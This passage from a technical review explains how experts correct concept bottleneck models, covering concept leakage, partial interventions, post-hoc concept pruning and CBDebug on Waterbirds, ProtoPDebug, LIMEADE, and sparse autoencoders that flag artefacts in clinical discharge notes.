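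The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here. To measure the ordinary network's concept error, the researchers fitted linear models to its activations after training, much as TCAV does. These linear models predicted the concepts clearly less accurately than the bottleneck model did, which supports training on the concepts when a practitioner knows them in advance.

The result depends on the task, though. Radiologists use these signs to decide the grade, so the ten concepts contain most of what the model needs.

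### Replacing a wrong value

Suppose that f is a simple weighted sum, with each concept scored from 0 to 3 (the weights are invented):

grade = 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs + 0.1 × sclerosis

For one knee, g predicts 1 for narrowing, 2 for spurs and 0 for sclerosis, so the grade is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.3. A radiologist sees that the supposed spurs are an image artefact and changes the 2 to 0. The model then recomputes the grade as 0.5. If the true grade is 0, the error falls from 1.3 to 0.5.

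Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted values with the radiologists' recorded scores. They corrected the concepts in the same order each time, starting with the one that had helped most on separate validation images. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error when all ten were corrected, as expected, because its f was trained on the radiologists' own scores.

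No radiologist corrected the model live, and the way the data were compiled may inflate the result. The study scored most signs only for participants who had ever reached grade 2 in either knee, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. "Correcting" a concept to one of these zeros therefore also gives the model a clue that the patient has a low grade.

A correction changes one prediction but not the model. If the same artefact appears in the next X-ray, the radiologist has to make the same correction again. Koh and colleagues list learning from corrections as an open problem.

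### Whether a concept is present and whether it should count

Correcting a value specifies whether a bone spur is present in an image, while importance feedback specifies how much a bone spur should count. Confusing the two can make a model worse. In the chest-drain score from earlier, 4c₁ + 2c₂ − 3, a patient whose lung has recovered but who still has the drain should get a low score. If g misses the drain, the score is suitably low at −3. A radiologist who correctly reports the drain raises the score to +1, because the drain's weight is wrong.

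When f is linear, each concept has one weight, so the practitioner can act directly on feedback about a concept's importance. If a radiologist says that bone spurs should count half as much, the practitioner can change their weight from 0.4 to 0.2. For any knee that scores 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, the output of f then falls from 1.3 to 0.9, whether or not the spurs are real. The practitioner can also retrain f with the weight limited to a range, such as 0 to 0.2, which would suit the lawyer's comment about a factor of "limited importance". Setting the weight to zero removes the concept for all inputs.

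Retraining can partly undo the change. If spurs and sclerosis usually occur together, limiting the weight for spurs may increase the weight for sclerosis. The expert would then need to review all the weights again.

The three-layer f that Koh and colleagues used for knees has no single weight for spurs, because the effect of spurs can depend on the other concepts. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that a model must have a form its user can reason about, so a user who can only reason in linear terms needs a linear model. Koh and colleagues also tried a linear f on the knees. Before any corrections, it was about as accurate as the three-layer f, but correcting concepts helped it less, and they could not explain why. A practitioner who wants both kinds of feedback may therefore have to accept corrections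 that help less to get readable weights.

### How concept values carry extra information

Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model with λ = 0.01. When they replaced its predicted concept values with the true ones, its error in predicting the grade rose slightly. This is probably because of leakage, where the predicted values carry information about the grade that the concepts do not contain.

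An invented example shows how a radiologist's accurate correction can make the predicted grade worse. Suppose the concept is whether a spur is present, and g outputs ĉ = 0.70 for knees with a spur and grade 1, and ĉ = 0.95 for knees with a spur and grade 3. Both values mean "present", but f can learn to predict the grade as 8ĉ − 4.6, which gives 1 and 3. If a radiologist confirms the spur on a grade 1 knee and sets ĉ to 1, f predicts 3.4 instead of 1.

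*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the exact ("soft") values ĉ add about the label once the yes-or-no ("hard") values c are known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty. In the example, if grades 1 and 3 are equally common among knees with a spur, knowing that a spur is present leaves one bit of uncertainty about the grade. The exact value removes that uncertainty, so the leakage for these knees is one bit.

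Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with concepts that should have been useless. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained g to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", for which the correct answer was always no. They then trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using only g's two probabilities. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some digits look more like a four than others, so even small differences in the probabilities helped to identify the digit.

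This model used sequential training, so g had learned nothing about odd and even numbers. Training g without the label therefore doesn't prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried making the concept values uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, so each value could still contain information about the other concepts.

Rounding every value to yes or no leaves little room for extra information. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) round values this way in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* when they use one concept to predict another. But rounding also discards the model's uncertainty about a borderline spur, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a lot of information about an image. Independent training is another remedy, because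 f learns only from the true values and so cannot learn a code like 0.70 and 0.95.

A practitioner can test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this test and finds no sign of leakage in its own model. But a low leakage score is not always a good sign. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no leakage scored low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from the concepts, which would make correcting its concepts pointless.

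### Missing concepts

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues used three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, and the label was positive when at least two were present. They gave a jointly trained model only two of the concepts. The best possible AUC from the true values of those two is 0.875, but the model reached 0.999 because its values for them also contained information about the third.

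Koh and colleagues suggest a side channel, a direct path from the image to the prediction that bypasses the concepts. But the side channel may also carry information about spurs, so a radiologist who sets "spur" to zero may remove only part of the spur's influence on the prediction.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary when concepts are missing, and harmless if corrections still work. The proposed remedy is to add a term to the training loss:

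L_int = Σᵢ L_Y(prediction for xᵢ after replacing all concept values with the true ones, yᵢ)

The model then has to predict well after a full correction, which encourages it to keep each concept's information where a correction can change it. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on photographs of 200 bird species, using only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 extra unlabelled numbers and the new loss term identified 73.3%. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the bottleneck did, and still improved when the experimenters corrected those predictions.

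Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the weights in the two models' linear f. For each species, the models shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights, about as many as two training runs of the plain bottleneck did. This is encouraging for experts who review weights, but it doesn't show that the concepts dominate the prediction. The 500 unlabelled numbers raised accuracy by about 26 points, so together they matter a lot even if few of them have a large weight. Many small contributions, like those of the 400 drain pixels, can be easy to miss in a ranked list.

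A radiologist with little time will usually correct only one or two values, and L_int does not cover that case. Suppose the true scores are 1 for narrowing, 2 for spurs and 0 for sclerosis, for which the knee formula gives a grade of 1.3. The model predicts 2, 1 and 0, which gives 1.4 because its two errors nearly cancel. If the radiologist corrects only the spurs, the grade rises to 1.8. It reaches 1.3 only after the radiologist also corrects the narrowing.

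In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on the bird photographs. They trained models on 80 lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss at some point rose above its level before any correction. The harm tended to be greater when the list of concepts explained less of the task.

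They then added a penalty for each additional correction that increases the loss. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average size of the worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The remaining increases are averages over many images, and the effect on a single image can be much larger.

Another way to help with partial corrections is to use a model in which correcting one concept can also update related ones. Debot and colleagues' model does this by learning rules that predict some concepts from others. An expert can edit these rules during training, which is a form of domain-level feedback.

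### Whether a concept comes from the right part of the image

Even an accurate concept value may come from the wrong part of an image. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues showed this in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), using pictures of three playing cards. Each concept was the presence of a particular card. In one set of pictures, the two and four of hearts always appeared together, so either card was enough to show that the other was present. The model predicted the concepts with 99.99% accuracy, but for most of them the heatmaps did not single out the right card. When the cards appeared in varied combinations, 70% to 80% of the positive attribution for most concepts fell on the right card.

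Furby and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. The concepts were 13 observations, such as fracture, enlarged heart and support devices, and the label was "no findings". They checked the heatmaps against outlines that two radiologists had drawn for another study. For some concepts, the models mostly used the right region. In one example, the heatmap for fluid around the lung fell within its outline, the one for an enlarged heart covered only part of its outline, and the one for a support device missed its outline.

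Overall, at most a little under 40% of the positive attribution fell inside the outlines. The share for negative attribution was almost the same, so the heatmaps barely separated evidence for a concept from evidence against it. The clearest result was that, on a version of the data in which all images with a given label had the same concepts, the models used similar regions for every concept, as they had with the hearts.

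A radiologist who corrects "fracture" would probably assume that the model based its prediction on the bone. If the model has instead learned that fractures and support devices tend to occur together, its fracture value will be wrong for patients who have only one of them. The best protection is training data with varied combinations of concepts, which a practitioner can check for before training by counting how often each pair occurs together.

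### The cost of labels and experts who are unsure

Labeling the concepts takes the most effort in building a bottleneck model. The knee model needed ten values for each of 25,049 training and validation images, or about 250,000 values, although many were the zeros that the researchers filled in. For most signs, one radiologist scored the X-ray, while two graded each X-ray.

Concept labels can offset some of their cost by reducing the number of images needed. With about a quarter of the data, the sequential model matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. The sequential model needs 11 labels per image, including the grade, while the ordinary network needs only the grade, so training on a quarter of the images still takes 2.75 times as many labels. If every label costs the same, the sequential model is cheaper when one label costs less than about 43% of the price of obtaining an image.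 This is plausible when a new image requires another patient visit and the radiologist is already looking at the X-ray.

CheXpert's training labels took less work to produce, because a program extracted them from existing radiology reports. Radiologists labelled only the 234 validation images and 668 test images. But radiologists often express doubt in their reports. Furby and colleagues counted every uncertain observation as present, so a model trained on these labels learns "possible fracture" and "fracture" as the same concept.

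Experts can also be unsure when they correct a model. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests on birds assume that experts never make mistakes. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins and colleagues, 2023) studies corrections from people who may be uncertain about a concept. An interface could let a radiologist enter 0.7 to mean "70% sure that there is a spur", but f may not treat 0.7 as a probability. In independent training on yes-or-no labels, f receives only 0s and 1s as inputs. With leakage, 0.7 may even encode a particular grade, as in the earlier example.

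A safer method is to compute the grade for both answers and average the two, weighted by their probabilities. If the grade is 2 with a spur and 1 without one, a radiologist who is 70% sure there is a spur gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. A linear f gives the same result when the radiologist enters 0.7 directly, but a nonlinear f may not. Five uncertain concepts give 32 combinations to average, and the probabilities of those combinations depend on which concepts tend to occur together.

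### When several sets of concepts fit the data

A model trained on the final label alone needs fewer labels, but it often fails to learn the right concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows why. In its task, a model looks at two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The intended concepts are the digits themselves, but a model can be just as accurate if it only learns whether each digit is odd or even.

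They counted the wrong solutions that fit the labels perfectly. For digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 when f is fixed to the correct rule and about 100,000 when the model also learns f. In tests with all ten digits, one model that learned f had an F1 score of 0.99 for the label and 0.07 for the concepts. Giving a model the correct rule raised the concept score only to 0.43.

A few labels can remove much of this ambiguity. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes a model that learns digits from their sums. If the sum is 10, nine pairs fit, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. One labelled image of each digit is enough for the model to tell which pair is in the picture.

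Labeling every concept still leaves f ambiguous. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a model on pairs of digits, leaving out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. Without concept labels, the model's F1 score on the omitted pairs was 0.01. With labels for every concept, the score rose only to 0.40, because several rules for combining the digits fit the pairs the model had seen. When they also trained f directly on the true digits and their labels, the score reached 0.97, but f still had not fully learned the intended rule.

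The same ambiguity can affect a knee model. If spurs and narrowing nearly always occur together, the data cannot show how much each should count, and two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. Importance feedback is especially useful here, since a radiologist may know from medicine how much each matters.

A practitioner could offer the expert a choice of models instead of asking for weights. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train several bottleneck models at once, with a loss that keeps each one accurate and rewards differences between their predicted concept values. An expert can then pick the model that relies on the most sensible concepts, without retraining. But if all the models predicted every concept perfectly, their concept values would be identical, so some of the rewarded differences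 may be errors or leakage. Before choosing, the expert would need to check how accurately each model predicts the concepts, as well as how it weights them.

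## Bird photographs: deleting unwanted concepts and retraining

Training a concept bottleneck like the knee model requires concept labels for every image, and a radiologist's correction changes only one prediction. Researchers working with bird photographs have tried to avoid both problems by adding named concepts to an existing network, asking people which ones should not affect its predictions, and then changing the model so that this feedback applies to every image.

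A common test is Waterbirds, a dataset for checking whether a classifier relies on the background. According to *SwordBench* (2026), its makers took photographs from a standard bird collection and replaced the backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, give the number of training images in each group:

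| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that looked only at the background would be right for 95% of these images but wrong for every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which *SAGE* (2026) defines as the lowest accuracy in any combination of class and spurious cue, and which would be 0% for this classifier.

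### Adding concepts to an existing network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert a trained network in three steps:

1. Choose a list of concepts and find a direction vᵢ for each one among the network's activations.
2. Compute how far each image's activations a(x) extend along each direction.
3. Train a new final layer that predicts the class from these numbers alone, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

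In symbols, with wₖᵢ as the weight of concept i for class k:

cᵢ(x) = a(x) · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖²

score of class k = Σᵢ wₖᵢcᵢ(x) + bₖ

The directions can come from a linear classifier, as in TCAV, trained on 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. These images can belong to a different collection, so nobody has to label the model's training data. The directions can also come from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP represents images and words in the same space, so typing "lake" gives a direction for lakes. CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, a sign of melanoma.

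A penalty on the final layer sets many of its weights to zero, which leaves a short list of concepts for each class. On skin lesions, a bottleneck with only eight concepts had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On photographs of 100 kinds of everyday things, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%, probably because 170 general concepts could not separate such similar classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised accuracy to 68.0% by adding a second linear model that predicts directly from the activations. Like any side channel, this second model may carry information about a concept that an expert has deleted.

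### Half a minute of pruning

Deleting a concept here means setting its weight for a class to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether people can choose the right concepts to delete. They set up nine tasks with five classes each. In each task, one class always appeared with something irrelevant during training. For example, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, but none of the test photographs did.

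The participants were 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers. For each task, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. They did not know what the spurious cue was and didn't see the model's accuracy until they had finished. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

| Change to the model | Accuracy on the affected class |
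|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random deletion of as many concepts | 60.4% |
| Deletion by participants | 71.9% |
| Automatic deletion using test data | 74.0% |
| Retraining on data from the test setting | 82.4% |

The automatic method repeatedly deleted whichever of the ten concepts was the one whose removal most improved test accuracy. The participants achieved over 80% of its gain without any data from the new setting. Every participant improved the model on average, but only eight improved it in all nine tasks. The gain also varied between tasks, with accuracy rising from 52.0% to 78.7% for keyboards but only from 58.0% to 60.7% for paintings that had appeared with lamps.

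These tasks needed only everyday knowledge, so they show that people can use the interface but not how well specialists would agree about harder concepts. The result may also be fragile. In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated the work and confirmed that the conversion preserves accuracy and doesn't need labelled concept data, but they could not reproduce the claim that editing the weights corrects the model as a whole.

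Automatic pruning can also work without test labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) ranks concepts by how much their values shift when the images are corrupted. Dropping the most sensitive 22% to 41% and retraining the final layer improved accuracy on corrupted images. However, this method targets sensitivity to corruption, not irrelevance, so it may keep a stable lake detector that has nothing to do with the bird.

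### Why deletion can fail

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a positive score means "waterbird", and the model is:

score = 3 × lake + 0.5 × hooked beak − 1.5

A waterbird with a hooked beak scores 2 on a lake and −1 on land. If an expert deletes "lake", the bird scores −1 in both places, so the model now gets both wrong. The model had learned so little about beaks that almost nothing useful remains, and the constant of −1.5 was only appropriate in combination with the deleted weight.

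Rescaling the remaining weights after deleting a concept can help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a separate test with ten tasks in which they knew the spurious concept. Deleting it raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. When they also enlarged the class's other positive weights to restore the original total, accuracy reached 75.0%. For example, if "cat" has a weight of 3 for keyboards and two other concepts have 1 each, deleting "cat" reduces the total from 5 to 2, and multiplying the other weights by 2.5 restores it. Rescaling keeps the class competitive with the other four, but it can't supply knowledge that the model never learned.

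Enouen and Galhotra found that average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 25.8% to 13.9% when users deleted background concepts from a post-hoc bottleneck. The model used only about 10 to 30 concepts, and the researchers suspect it left out many features of the birds because the background was so informative. Another kind of bottleneck, with 100 to 200 concepts, improved slightly after deletion.

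Deletion can also fail because the remaining concepts still carry the deleted signal. A concept called "green primary color" is meant to describe the bird, but its value may rise when there are leaves behind the bird. This resembles the leakage in the knee models. Retraining on the same photographs can make it worse, because the background still predicts the label. Before deletion, the five most important concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After deletion and ordinary retraining, "bamboo" was among the top five instead.

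A concept's name may not match what it measures. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that bottlenecks built from random directions were nearly as accurate as those built from named concepts. With enough random directions, the final layer can reconstruct the original activations, so the model's accuracy need not depend on what the concepts are supposed to mean.

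They also built bottlenecks for artificial pictures of shapes, where the true concepts were known. When they learned the directions from pictures in a very different style, the concepts were 98% accurate on those pictures but only 77% accurate on the actual task. The final layer compensated for the errors and classified every test picture correctly. When they replaced that layer with the correct rule for combining the concepts, accuracy fell to 21%. An expert who deletes "striped" from such a model may be deleting something else, and could not tell from the model's accuracy.

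### Turning marked concepts into image weights

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. The expert marks each concept "keep" or "remove", and the program deletes the unwanted ones. It then does the following:

1. **Label.** It records how strongly each deleted concept was active in every training image. If the expert removed "lake" and "forest", each image gets two numbers, which serve as approximate labels for its background.
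2. **Reweight.** It makes a copy of the data in which the class labels are shuffled among the images. Shuffling breaks the link between label and background. A classifier then learns to tell real pairs of label and background from shuffled ones.
3. **Augment.** It alters some images by adding pictures of the deleted concepts.
4. **Retrain.** It trains the model on the altered images, counting each one according to its weight.

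In the second step, let p be the probability that an image's label and background come from the shuffled data. The image's weight is:

u = p / (1 − p)

A waterbird in a forest is rare in the real data but more common after shuffling. If the classifier gives it p = 0.8, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A waterbird on a lake might get p = 0.2 and a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. An error on the forest image then counts 16 times as much during retraining as the same error on the lake image.

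The weight estimates how many times as common a combination of label and background would be if the two were unrelated. Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have land backgrounds. If label and background were unrelated, about 1,113 × 3,554/4,795 = 825 images would show waterbirds on land. Only 56 do, so the ideal weight for each of them is 825/56, or about 14.7. For a waterbird on water, the same calculation gives about 0.27.

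With one user's feedback, the average weights were 7.1 for waterbirds on land and 0.6 for waterbirds on water. These weights correctly favor waterbirds on land, but by much less than the ideal weights would, probably because the concept activations are imperfect labels for the background. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the waterbird images, and the weights raise their share of the total waterbird weight to about 39%, compared with 74% under ideal weights.

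Augmentation targets the images with low weights, where the background agrees with the label. CBDebug calculates the probability of altering an image by subtracting its weight from the largest weight, rescaling the results to run from 0 to 1, and squaring them. If the weights run from 0.25 to 4, an image with a weight of 1 has a probability of (3/3.75)² = 0.64. CBDebug might then blend a waterbird on a lake with a picture of bamboo, keeping 75% of the original, and leave the label as "waterbird". Bamboo then appears with both classes, which makes it a less useful cue.

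The expert does the same task as in simple pruning. CBDebug makes the background a poor predictor in the training data, so using it improves the model's predictions much less during training. The penalty on a concept direction, described for the eye scans and skin lesions, instead acts on the model's sensitivity to the concept.

### Accuracy before and after

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on two kinds of bottleneck: a post-hoc one with concepts named in words, and PIP-Net, which learns its concepts as recurring patches of the training images. Users judge a PIP-Net concept by looking at ten examples. Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts for both models on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog images in which the spurious cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

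The table gives average worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Deletion only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 | 52.4 | – | – |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
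| Augmentation without reweighting | 75.5 | 55.6 | 25.9 | 86.3 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

CBDebug improved on the original model in all four cases, by 5 to 26 percentage points. After retraining on Waterbirds, the post-hoc model's top five concepts for each class all described birds (for example, "duck-like body" and "olive crown"). Reweighting accounts for this model's whole gain on Waterbirds. Adding augmentation may even have reduced the gain, but the difference between 55.6% and 51.9% means little because the standard deviation between sessions was about 16 points. PIP-Net gained most from using both steps. Changing how strongly augmentation favours low-weight images made little difference.

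The human feedback also seems to have helped. Some methods estimate which images go against a spurious cue from how hard they are for the model to learn. The better of two such methods reached 75.4% with PIP-Net on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, compared with CBDebug's 79.4% and 57.3%.

On Waterbirds, the students agreed much more about PIP-Net's patches (98% on average) than about the named concepts (51%). A patch shows what the model has picked out, while a user has to guess what a concept named "green primary color" responds to. None of the students was an ornithologist. The instructions explained spurious cues and warned that the list of named concepts contained some.

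Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, which judged each named concept from a short description of the task and deleted more concepts than the students did. With these deletions, worst-group accuracy after CBDebug was 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, so the language model's feedback was about as useful as the students' on these everyday tasks.

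On two further datasets, they used only this automated feedback. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond from dark hair, and few of the blond people are men. Worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On images of skin lesions with artefacts such as rulers and ink marks, the AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.58, a large improvement but still only slightly better than guessing.

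### Forgetting image patches

ProtoPDebug, the earlier method in the table, changes the model's concepts directly. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, designed it for networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples, called prototypes. A user looks at each prototype and marks it as something to forget or, optionally, something to keep. The program then retrains the network with an extra penalty:

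(1/K) Σₖ max act(p, q)

For each of the K classes, the maximum runs over the class's prototypes p and the forbidden patches q. The activation act(p, q) measures how similar the two are:

act(p, q) = log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε)

Here d is the distance between them and ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, the activation is about 9.2 for an exact match and 0.69 at a distance of 1. Moving prototypes away from the forbidden patches therefore lowers the penalty. A similar term rewards prototypes for staying close to the patches the user wants to keep.

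Bontempelli and colleagues first added coloured squares to the training photographs of three bird species. Marking one example of each square was enough for the network to match one trained without squares. A square looks the same wherever it appears, so one mark applies to all the images. An older method that penalises prototypes for responding to irrelevant pixels did worse, even when it was given outlines for every training image.

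Correcting for natural backgrounds took more than one round of feedback. After a user rejected a prototype that showed tree branches, the network learned one that showed a chain. Two rounds of feedback removed the remaining faults, and the average F1 score for five species rose from 0.56 to 0.62. On chest X-rays for COVID-19, several rounds raised the F1 score on images from other collections from 0.26 to 0.54.

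A chain replaced the branches, which suggests why ProtoPDebug did not help in Enouen and Galhotra's test. The penalty rules out particular patches, but using other parts of the background still helps the network fit the training data. Enouen and Galhotra also collected feedback only once per session, while ProtoPDebug was designed for repeated rounds, so their comparison may understate what it can do.

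### A concept that matters for only some classes

CBDebug assumes that a concept is either spurious for the whole task or not spurious at all. Enouen and Galhotra made this assumption to keep the feedback simple, and list it as a limitation. The assumption causes little trouble with only two classes, waterbird and landbird. But Bontempelli and colleagues point out that snow can be good evidence for "winter" and irrelevant for telling a dog from a wolf. If one model had to recognise all three, marking "snow" for removal would also take away a useful cue for winter.

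CBDebug also cannot represent the eye doctor's request that HMA count less for level 1, because it is designed to make a marked concept unrelated to all the labels. ProtoPDebug can store forbidden patches separately for each class, and in a post-hoc bottleneck a practitioner can delete a concept's weight for one class and keep its weights for the others. A practitioner who needs class-specific feedback might start with one of these methods, then check worst-group accuracy to see whether the cue has returned through another concept.

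### Advice as extra examples

CBDebug needs a model with named concepts, which many models lack. *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) converts feedback into training examples for any model that can be retrained. It first fits a simple model that imitates the opaque one and explains its predictions in readable terms. The user marks a term as positive or negative. LIMEADE then finds or creates examples that contain the term, labels them accordingly and adds them to the training data. Examples closer to the one the user was looking at can get more weight, because the feedback may apply only in that context.

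A public website that recommends computer science papers used this method. It represents each paper as a list of unnamed numbers computed from the title and abstract, so a user who wants more papers about "fairness" has no number to change. The program takes the 100 papers in which the term is most prominent, averages their numbers and adds the result as one liked paper. If there were only two such papers, at (1, 2) and (3, 4), the new example would be (2, 3). This translates the concept back into features, even though nobody knows what each number means.

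In one study, 21 participants each built one list of recommendations with LIMEADE and another by only rating papers. All 21 felt more in control with LIMEADE, and 17 trusted it more. But when they rated new recommendations without knowing which system had produced them, the ratings did not differ significantly, and the average was slightly higher for the system without LIMEADE. A practitioner who measured only satisfaction would have concluded that the advice improved the recommendations.

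Records from 30 lists on the public website were more encouraging. Ranking quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.884 to 0.899 when the model had only two rated papers, and from 0.908 to 0.913 when it had ten. The improvement was statistically significant only when Lee and colleagues combined the results from all sample sizes.

The pattern was similar for 20 image classifiers that each started with two training images. LIMEADE raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for adding two more labelled images. The advice was simulated using existing outlines of the objects. With ten training images, there was no significant gain. Advice of this kind may therefore be most useful when labelled examples are scarce.

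In LIMEADE, a term marked as negative counts as evidence *against* a class, whereas removing "lake" in CBDebug means that lakes should not count either way. Correcting the bird classifier with negative advice could therefore train it to label birds on lakes as landbirds.

On the website, explaining the model also conflicted with collecting feedback on it. Once a user had asked for more papers about "fairness", that term dominated the explanations and left few new terms to rate. Lee and colleagues therefore chose the displayed terms partly at random, while still favouring influential ones. This gave users more to comment on, but the explanations sometimes left out the terms that mattered most.

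## Clinical notes and chest X-rays: concepts found and labelled by machine

Correcting the bird classifiers required a model with concepts that people could recognise, and people had named most of them in advance. Nobody has a list of everything in a hospital discharge note that a model might use to predict what happens to the patient next. A doctor could name heart failure or palliative care, but would probably not think of semicolons or the placeholders that replace patients' names in research data. A sparse autoencoder can find candidate concepts in a network's activations without labels, but a person or another model then has to work out what each one means.

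### Learning a dictionary of concepts

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations, a, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, trained a standard version on images of prostate tissue:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(a − b_d) + bₑ)

â = W_d z + b_d

loss = ‖â − a‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first line, the encoder, computes how strongly each latent is present. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the latents' directions. Latent j's direction, dⱼ, is column j of W_d. The loss penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations â and the total strength of the latents. The second penalty pushes most latents to zero. Witte and colleagues turned 768 activations into 3,840 latents. A dictionary can be larger than the list of activations because only a few of its entries are needed at a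 time.

Suppose there are two activations, three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and no constants b. The activations (3, 4) equal 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, at a penalty of 7λ. They also equal 5 times the third direction, at a penalty of 5λ, so the loss is lower when only the third latent is used. If the network uses (0.6, 0.8) to represent palliative care, that latent will track palliative care. But the loss rewards short descriptions of the activations whether or not they match concepts that doctors use, so some latents may have no meaning that anyone can recognise.

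The penalty on total strength also shrinks the values of useful latents. Newer "TopK" versions avoid this by keeping the k strongest latents and setting the rest to zero. "Matryoshka" versions nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, so that the first latents represent broad concepts and later ones add detail.

Finding concepts by machine has the clearest advantage over a prepared list where experts don't record what they see. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on representations of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and found 4,285 latents. Nearly half of the imaging latents that predicted later disease corresponded to things that radiologists' reports did not consistently mention. Other latents isolated tubes, drains and traces of surgery, which could distort predictions.

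### Artefacts in discharge notes

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used this approach to predict whether intensive care patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Their data included 49,832 discharge notes from 39,705 patients, and about 1,830 of the notes were followed by a death within 30 days. Templates, separators and section headings can predict death in one hospital's records because of how its staff write notes, but these patterns may disappear when the template changes.

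Their method, CAST, has five steps:

1. **Find.** Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations at one layer of a medical language model. The main version has 8,192 latents, of which 64 can be active for each token (a word or part of a word).
2. **Describe.** Show Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google language model, the ten passages in which a latent is most active. It describes the latent in a sentence or two, assigns it to one of seven categories, such as "clinical" or "formatting artefact", and judges whether it is related to death.
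3. **Select.** Repeat the second step three times. A latent goes on the list S of latents to suppress only if all three runs call it an artefact of formatting or of the removal of names and dates, and none calls it related to death.
4. **Subtract.** Remove the contribution of these latents from the activations, and fine-tune the later layers to predict death from what remains.
5. **Attribute.** Compute how much each latent contributed to each prediction.

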